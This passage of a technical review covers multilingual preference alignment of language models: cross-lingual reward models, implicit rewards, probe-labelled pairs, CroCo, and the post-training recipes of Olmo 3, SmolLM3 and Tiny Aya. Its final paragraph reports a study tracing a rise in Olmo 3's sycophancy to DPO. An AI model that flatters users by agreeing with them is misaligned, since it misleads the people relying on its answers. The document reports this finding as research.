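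*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with reward models trained on machine translations of the same pairs. The table gives their accuracy on a translated test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B, translated pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, English pairs | Qwen2.5-3B, translated pairs | Qwen2.5-3B, English pairs |
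|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English pairs did better than translated pairs in every row, but the experiment included no judgments by Korean or Chinese speakers, so it does not show that English judgments are better than theirs. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the Llama model trained on English pairs scored 54.7%, barely above chance, against 68.7% for the one trained on translated pairs. Its average was still higher because it led by almost 27 points on reasoning questions. Those questions include a lot of computer code, which translation may have damaged in the training pairs.

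The researchers then used these reward models to label DPO data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all four languages, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, in Spanish. They beat labels from the target-language reward models in every language except Chinese, where the two tied.

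Later reward models are more accurate. M-RewardBench (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2025) tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers after translation into 23 languages. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports an average of 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that was trained only on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B. GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.5%. Skywork scored between 90.2% and 91.3% in the six European languages listed in the paper, which puts its average for the other 17 at about 87.3%. These figures measure how often a model's choice matches the original label after translation, and speakers of the target language might have chosen differently.

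### Translation scores and implicit rewards

MAPO, from She, Zou and colleagues (2024), labels preferences with a translation model. As Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, it scores how consistent answers in a less common language are with the answer in a dominant one, and labels the more consistent answer as preferred. This suits mathematics, the kind of reasoning task MAPO was designed for, because a correct solution has much the same content in any language, but it is less suitable for poetry, since a good Swahili poem need not resemble the English one. Any mistake in the dominant language's answer also carries over into the labels.

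Yang and colleagues get their labels from a model that has already had DPO in English. Such a model comes with an implicit reward, and their method, implicit cross-lingual rewarding (ICR), applies it to answers in other languages:

score = β log [ π(y | English prompt) / π_ref(y | English prompt) ] − α × length of y

To score a Spanish answer, ICR pairs it with the English version of the question and an instruction to answer in Spanish. The model learned its preferences from English prompts, so this keeps the question in a familiar language. Implicit rewards tend to favour long answers, and the last term offsets this.

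The researchers compared ICR's labels with GPT-4o's choices on 100 pairs per language. The other languages in the table are Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Method of scoring | English | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt (ICR) | 71% | 65% |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the answer's language | 71% | 56% |
| Implicit reward, answer translated into English | 71% | 47% |
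| Separate reward model trained on chat preferences | 65% | 62% |

Translating the answers reduced the labels to chance accuracy. With 400 pairs, ICR's lead over the separate reward model could be due to chance, but its lead over the other two implicit rewards is too large for that.

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and ran DPO with an added likelihood term. After two rounds, Llama-3-8B's average length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across English and the other four languages had risen from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run on rarer languages, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The win rates in this run are not adjusted for length, and answers in the main experiment grew by a third. The gain in Swahili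 may have been small because the model could rarely write a good Swahili answer to use as the preferred one in a pair.

### Spreading 500 labels with a probe

English preferences are a poor substitute when a model's users want something different. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) start instead from up to 500 labelled pairs from the target group. They run each answer through a language model, record the activations in its middle layers, and train a linear probe on them to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe then labels 50,000 more pairs for preference training.

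The probes were right on 58% to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset on which human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. Small models did no better than chance when asked directly which answer was better, so their activations contained information missing from their stated choices. In seven languages, including Chinese, Russian and Japanese, probes reached 65% to 69%. The researchers also tested probes in African languages, but on classifying sentiment rather than preferences. Accuracy was above 70% in most of them and 58% to 60% in Amharic. The researchers did not train a model on probe labels in any of these languages.

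Labels that are 60% right give DPO a weak signal. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so in every 100 pairs the 40 wrong labels cancel 40 of the 60 right ones, leaving a fifth of the signal that perfect labels would give. Later in training, DPO keeps widening the margin on wrongly labelled pairs too. In the experiments on HH-RLHF, using 500 labels and a probe worked as well as using between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels directly, but clearly worse than using 50,000.

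Galatolo and Beloucif report that IPO tolerates these labels much better, and its fixed target gap would help explain this. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on probe labels often beat those trained on the original labels. But on the other two datasets, the models trained on probe labels mostly did worse than IPO models trained on random labels. Useful labels should not produce worse models than random ones, so the IPO runs may have had some other problem, and their apparent robustness is hard to interpret.

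Their most relevant finding for English reward models comes from PRISM, a dataset that records where each annotator is from. When they grouped the pairs of preferred and rejected answers by location and age, the two kinds of answer had distinct average activations in a pretrained model. In the aligned version of the same model, the difference was smaller or absent. They conclude that a model aligned to one population's preferences is a poor judge of another's.

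### Training both ways on the same prompts

In CroCo (cross-lingual contrastive preference tuning), Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts for SFT and DPO. They machine-translated 20,000 English examples from Olmo 3's SFT data into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then trained EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, which could both already follow instructions.

Each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's mean became the rejected response. If the scores were normally distributed, only one or two of the 64 answers would fall below that point, so the rule picks one of the worst answers but not necessarily the very worst. This rule comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), who found that,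 in English, a rejected response near this point worked better than the lowest-scoring one.

The researchers compared DPO on these pairs with two kinds of SFT. One used the answers in the original dataset, translated for every language except English. The other used the model's own highest-scoring answers, the preferred responses in the DPO pairs. They also trained EuroLLM-9B on answers that aya-3B had written. The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and common sense, after training on all seven languages together.

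| Language | Score before | SFT, dataset answers | SFT, own best answers | DPO, own pairs | SFT, aya-3B's best answers | DPO, aya-3B's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −8.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | −6.3 | +1.7 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −6.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.7 |
| English | 56.8 | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| French | 52.2 | −6.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −7.5 | +0.1 |
| German | 47.4 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +0.5 |
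| Italian | 54.3 | −9.9 | +5.0 | −1.3 | −7.4 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −4.8 | −2.1 | +0.9 | −6.4 | +0.3 |
| Average | 56.5 | −6.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −6.8 | +0.2 |

SFT on the dataset's answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's score by between 3.8 and 9.9 points. DPO on self-generated pairs never lowered either model's score by more than 1.3 points, whether training used one language or all seven.

DPO's gains were small, however. On aya-3B, the 14 changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.6, and only seven were positive. The paper's text reports 11 gains, but its results table does not support that number. Scores on individual tests changed much more. After DPO on Spanish alone, EuroLLM-9B's score on one Spanish knowledge test fell from 63.4 to 53.1, while DPO on Italian alone raised its score on an Italian one from 52.6 to 62.0. Italian has only three tests, so one change of that size can dominate the Italian average.

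The same pattern held in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data. SFT on the dataset's answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points, SFT on the model's own best answers changed them by at most 0.3, and DPO raised them by 0.2 to 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also report that CroCo beats ICR and MAPO, but they tested an existing 8B model trained with ICR and a 13B model trained with MAPO instead of applying those methods to their own models. The ICR model scored 40.7 in German, 6.7 points below EuroLLM-9B before training and 1.7 below aya-3B. Those gaps may reflect the starting models more than the methods.

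The benefit was clearer on open-ended questions, though its size depended on the judge. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, EuroLLM-9B's length-adjusted win rate against its earlier version was between 53.8% and 58.4% in the seven languages, and aya-3B's was between 55.5% and 66.3%. With Magistral-Small as the judge, EuroLLM-9B's win rate was still above 50% in every language, but aya-3B's was 47.4% in English, 49.3% in Danish, and no higher than 54.9% in any language. Qwen is the more accurate judge on M-RewardBench, but it belongs to the same model family as the reward model that chose the pairs, so it may share some of that model's preferences. The study has no human evaluation.

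The researchers then trained EuroLLM-9B separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. With the Qwen judge, DPO beat the starting model in all four and did better than either kind of SFT. All 14 languages in the study are European and use the Latin script, so the results provide little evidence about Amharic or Bengali. Online DPO gave no benefit in a small Danish test, whereas Dang and colleagues found that online training helped.

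### Is the right order enough?

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by the kind of data each loss needs. SFT needs demonstrations that are correct at every token, because it also trains the model to reproduce a translator's mistakes, while a preference loss only needs the two answers in a pair to be in the right order. If a reward model scores every Danish answer three points too low, the same two answers still form the pair, in the same order.

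With 64 answers to choose from, it is easy to find two far enough apart in score that the reward model almost certainly ranks them correctly. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with half their variance reflecting real differences in quality and half random error. The model would pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 64 answers would be better than one scoring two standard deviations below the mean about 99.9% of the time. This may be why mediocre reward models proved useful in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Choosing extremes does not protect against systematic error, however. If a reward model overrates long answers, the highest-scoring ones will tend to be long, so choosing them strengthens the bias.

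CroCo translated only the prompts for its DPO pairs, and the model wrote both responses directly in the target language. The experiment therefore does not test whether pairs tolerate translation errors in the answers. Its most direct evidence is a comparison of English-only training with training in each target language. SFT on the dataset's answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's average score in the six non-English languages by 1.8 points with English data and 3.6 with translated data. DPO raised the average by 0.4 points with English data and 0.9 with target-language data, but the advantage of target-language data comes entirely from Italian. In the other five languages, the average gains were 0.6 from English data and 0.3 from target-language data.

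SFT on the model's own best answers is a closer control, since it uses the same preferred responses as DPO. For EuroLLM-9B, this removed nearly all the damage, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the loss. Imitating aya-3B's best answers was slightly worse than imitating the dataset's, even though aya-3B had also written its answers directly in each language. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from imitating a weaker model, not from translation.

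The results with aya-3B's answers also provide the best support for the argument from order. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on aya-3B's answers instead of its own, it lost 6.8 points under SFT but only 0.2 under DPO. As with Geng and colleagues' pairs from weak models, an answer that is a bad example to copy can still be the better of two. The 0.2-point difference is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO's gains require on-policy data.

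The learning rate complicates all these comparisons. SFT used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and DPO used 5 × 10⁻⁶, forty times lower. The researchers chose both after trying several settings, but a method that changes the weights less also has less opportunity to damage them. The results for aya-3B make this a serious concern. In the seven-language runs, it lost an average of 7.4 points after SFT on its own best answers and 7.5 after SFT on the dataset's answers. The researchers had sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token. Training on such answers mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already ahead, so wrong tokens are unlikely to explain a seven-point loss. Running SFT at DPO's learning rate would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the updates.

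An earlier result also suggests that translation errors are not the main cause. Wu and colleagues found that SFT on summaries translated from another language produced much worse models than SFT on original data in the target language. They then translated the original data into the other language and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the subject matter and style. SFT on this data recovered most of the lost quality. In that experiment, the mismatch between datasets, such as news reports in one language and how-to articles in another, did more harm than translation.

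The responses in each pair do have to be ranked in the right order. In one variant of CroCo's seven-language training, the prompt was in the language of the rejected response, and the preferred response was in a different language. Scores fell in six of the seven languages, including by 4.7 points in French. The appendices suggest that the main seven-language runs also mixed languages within pairs, but with the prompt in the language of the preferred response. If so, DPO may have partly taught the model to answer in the language of the prompt.

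A developer can check how the reward model orders answers before training on that order. This matters most in languages where the reward model may be weak, as it was on Chinese chat in Hong and colleagues' test. If native speakers compared 300 pairs of answers, the developer could estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within about five percentage points. Those comparisons would cost far less than labelling a full training set, and if the reward model failed the check, the developer could use the same labels to train a probe.

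## What developers report about released models

Most developers who publish their recipes run SFT before preference training, but they differ in the size of each stage, the source of the preference pairs and what follows preference training.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of SFT and DPO, with new human comparisons of its models' answers in each round. Meta added a likelihood term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, and used no online reinforcement learning. It also left formatting tokens, such as the end marker, out of the DPO loss, because models had started to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that this happened because these tokens appear in both responses, so the loss tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time.

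The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 recipe, also from 2024, consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) adopted this recipe for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 939,344 prompts in the SFT data for the two smaller OLMo 2 models.

### The recipes side by side

The table lists six released models. Only Llama 3's entry includes an added likelihood term.

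| Model | Demonstrations | Preference loss | Preference pairs | Languages | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Total not published | DPO plus a likelihood term | Human comparisons of answers from recent Llama models | 8 | No |
| OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) | 939,344 | DPO | Answers from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4o | Mainly English | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | 1.8 billion tokens | Anchored preference optimization | Off-policy, from stronger and weaker models | 6 | No |
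| Olmo 3 Think (32B) | 2,253,916 | DPO | 200,000, with Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | Mainly English | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112, after SFT for Think | DPO | 259,922, about half from the same two Qwen models and half judged by GPT-4.1 | Mainly English | Yes |
| Tiny Aya Global | Mostly synthetic, plus 312,000 translated documents | A brief preference stage | Identity and safety | 70 | No |

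A published training recipe shows what a developer chose to release after comparing alternatives on its own tests, but it rarely shows which loss caused a gain. For example, between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI kept DPO but trained a new base model, more than doubled the number of demonstrations, changed the source of the preference pairs and extended reinforcement learning beyond mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter instruction model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 49.2% to 93.4%, but we can't tell from these two scores how much each change contributed.

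The labels can also hide differences between losses. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduces a model with 3 billion parameters. After pretraining, its developers trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, then ran SFT and anchored preference optimization (APO). Ettinger and colleagues list it as a model trained with SFT and DPO, but APO scores each response against the reference model separately. With r_w and r_l standing for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, one version of the loss is

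L = 1 − σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

Suppose that r_w is 0 and r_l is −2, so the preferred response's probability has not changed. The loss for this version of APO is then 0.619. If both rewards fall by 0.5, the margin is still 2 and the DPO loss is the same, but the APO loss rises to 0.698. This version of APO therefore penalizes likelihood displacement.

Weights & Biases reports that the SmolLM3 team then merged the resulting weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to maintain performance on long inputs, so the final model's behaviour depends on the merge as well as the loss.

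### How Olmo 3 uses each stage

Ettinger and colleagues built two main kinds of Olmo 3 model: Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For the Think models' SFT data, they collected prompts from public datasets and used two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to write most of the answers. Some prompts recur up to 16 times with different answers. Programs checked much of the code and instruction-following data, and the researchers dropped answers that failed. They trained for two epochs and merged the weights of two runs with different learning rates.

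They then ran one epoch of DPO. They filtered the preferred responses, for instance to remove answers in which a model claimed to be someone else's product, but not the rejected ones, because a wrong answer can still provide a useful contrast. They also tuned the number of pairs. In trials for the Instruct model, scores on chat and logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which adding more either didn't help or lowered the scores. Scores on competition mathematics were still improving at that point.

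The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs scored answers to mathematics, code and precise instruction-following prompts, and a language model scored general chat. The researchers left out the KL penalty and reported no resulting instability or over-optimization. They stopped training the first 32B Think model after 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300 steps for version 3.1.

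The Instruct models start from the Think models' SFT checkpoint, then go through their own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Starting from that checkpoint raised a 7B development model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. The next table shows how the 32B models' scores changed after each stage. Version 3.1 is the final model in both cases.

| Test | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, final | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, final |
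|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

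DPO helped most with chat, but reinforcement learning later reversed part of that gain in the Instruct model and all of it in the Think model. Reinforcement learning did more than DPO for mathematics and, in the Think model, for following precise instructions and for safety. The Think model's performance on other tests changed a great deal over the two stages, so its final chat score alone might make DPO seem more pointless than it was.

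Length may explain some of the Instruct model's gains from DPO. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so choosing Qwen3-32B's answer over Qwen3-0.6B's often means choosing the longer one. Before filtering, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of these pairs. Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered scores on mathematics tests, where longer answers help, but made the model more pleasant to use. It also improved the 7B model's scores after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model with shorter answers makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response in that stage.

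### Changing one stage at a time

Three of the institute's experiments come closer to isolating what preference training adds. The most useful one for comparing the losses started from a 7B Think model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten tests. More SFT, on the preferred responses from the DPO data, lowered the score on every test and reduced the average to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

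The prompts and preferred responses were the same, so neither explains the difference. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the preferred responses were weaker than the model's earlier demonstrations, so there was little to gain from imitating them. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the responses, was much stronger than the model being trained, averaging 83.2 on the same tests. SFT on its answers still did harm, which makes this result more striking than those of the earlier experiments with pairs from weak models.

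As with CroCo, the size of the updates may explain some of the difference. DPO also did not beat extra SFT on every benchmark. It lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2, slightly below the 76.0 after extra SFT.

Another experiment tested whether DPO is still worthwhile when reinforcement learning follows, by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the 7B Think model, one trained with DPO and one without.

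- SFT alone averaged 70.1 on the ten tests.
- SFT and DPO averaged 72.7.
- SFT and reinforcement learning averaged 71.9.
- All three stages averaged 74.1.

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points, and a 2.2-point advantage remained after reinforcement learning, so the two stages mostly taught the model different things. Reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8), although Ettinger and colleagues write that it brings greater improvements after DPO. Each figure comes from one run, and a third of DPO's final advantage comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions and the noisiest test in the institute's suite.

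The version without DPO also never trained on the 200,000 pairs, so the experiment measures the value of the whole stage, including what the model learned from Qwen3-32B's answers. It does not show that DPO was the best way to use the pairs.

The researchers also checked whether DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. They sampled up to 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model even with 32 attempts each. Its predictions had become more concentrated, which squeezing would also cause, but this did not reduce the range of math problems it could solve.

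In the third experiment, the researchers kept DPO and changed the pairs. The table gives a 7B Instruct model's average on nine tests.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
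| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 |

Updating the judge and the models did not improve results overall, apparently because nearly all the answers were now good and the two in each pair differed too little. Making the rejected answers worse helped, as expected under Geng and colleagues' hypothesis about the gap between responses. With the same loss, the average ranged from 55.4 to 60.4 depending on the pairs, a spread larger than many of the differences between preference losses in controlled comparisons.

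Combining the two kinds of pair raised the average score above that of the Qwen pairs alone, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The score on this collection of reasoning tasks rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

### A small preference stage for 70 languages

Olmo 3's developers trained and tested mainly in English. Aya, the only source they label as multilingual, supplied about 4% of the 32B Think model's demonstrations and 2% of its preference pairs. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers 70 languages. Its developers put most of their effort after pretraining into demonstrations.

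The Cohere team, which also built Aya 23, used machine translation to extend existing datasets to missing languages. For each language, they chose whichever of two translation models scored better on an automatic quality measure. They translated both prompt and answer when the original answer was good enough. Otherwise they translated only the prompt, and in some datasets had a language model rewrite it to sound more natural, refer to local customs or pose a harder problem.

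Gemma 3 27B, Cohere's Command A and DeepSeek-V3 then each answered the prompt in the target language. Command A compared the three answers and combined their best parts into one demonstration for SFT. A preference method could instead have made pairs from the same answers. Combining answers should help most where the teachers are unreliable in different ways, provided that Command A can recognize the good parts in the target language.

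The researchers next fine-tuned four versions of the base model. They trained one on data from all regions and the other three on regional mixtures, such as South Asian languages with English. Each run lasted three epochs and took less than a day on 16 GPUs. English made up the largest share of every mixture because some datasets existed only in English.

Only the global model then went through preference training, which taught it its name and which languages it supports while maintaining safety across languages. Salamanca and colleagues kept this stage small to avoid damaging what the model had learned and to make later adaptation easier. Their outline gives the purpose of the stage but not its loss or number of preference pairs.

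Finally, they merged each regional model with the global one. The simplest of the three merging methods they tried takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − t) × regional weights + t × global weights

Regional training had improved performance in the region's languages but could make instruction-following and safety less reliable elsewhere. Merging with the global model was meant to restore that reliability. If t is 0.3, the merged model also receives 30% of the change that preference training made to the global model's weights, so the regional models get their preference training through the merge. The developers checked that safety scores had not fallen.

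Tiny Aya Global scored 86.9% on open-ended questions in 66 languages, against 77.6% for the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B. The standard deviation across languages was 6.2 points for Tiny Aya and 24.9 for Gemma. On mathematics, Tiny Aya trailed slightly overall, 52.8% to 55.4%, but led 39.2% to 17.6% in African languages. Gemma comes from another developer and differs in pretraining, vocabulary and data, so these comparisons cannot show what Tiny Aya's preference stage contributed. That stage was small, so a developer can get fairly even results across languages without a large one.

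Tiny Aya answered safely 91.1% of the time on MultiJail. Command A judged the responses and had also shaped many of the training answers, so the score may partly reflect agreement with Command A's own standards.

Salamanca and colleagues also stopped using win rates during development because the rates could be misleading. In Welsh, an early version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 4B more than 90% of the time simply because it could produce Welsh text, whatever the quality. The team instead had GPT-4.1 rate accuracy, instruction-following, coherence and fluency from 1 to 7. The same problem is relevant to many of the multilingual experiments, since a high win rate in a rare language may mean only that the other model was very poor.

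### What other reports disclose

Developers vary widely in how much detail they report, even about models whose weights anyone can download. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model that covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, and its developers have released their instruction data along with the model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a Swiss multilingual model, which Ettinger and colleagues count among the few whose developers also release training data. *Command A* (2025) credits the model's performance partly to "self-refinement algorithms" and to merging expert models, and its developers released the weights for non-commercial use.

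Reports on closed models disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says the company fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but gives no details of the dataset's construction or the training method. System cards for later closed models typically focus on capabilities and safety tests. They usually name general training methods but seldom give a loss function or the number of preference pairs. DPO's popularity in published recipes may therefore be weak evidence of how the largest commercial models are trained. DPO may also be popular partly because it takes less computation, since it needs no new answers during training. For Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model, reinforcement learning used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate answers and another eight for training.

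Disclosure also lets outsiders find problems that a developer's own tests miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* could trace the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy to the DPO stage because the institute had released the preference pairs and the model after each stage. The higher rate persisted through reinforcement learning, but none of the benchmarks in the developers' stage-by-stage results was designed to measure sycophancy.
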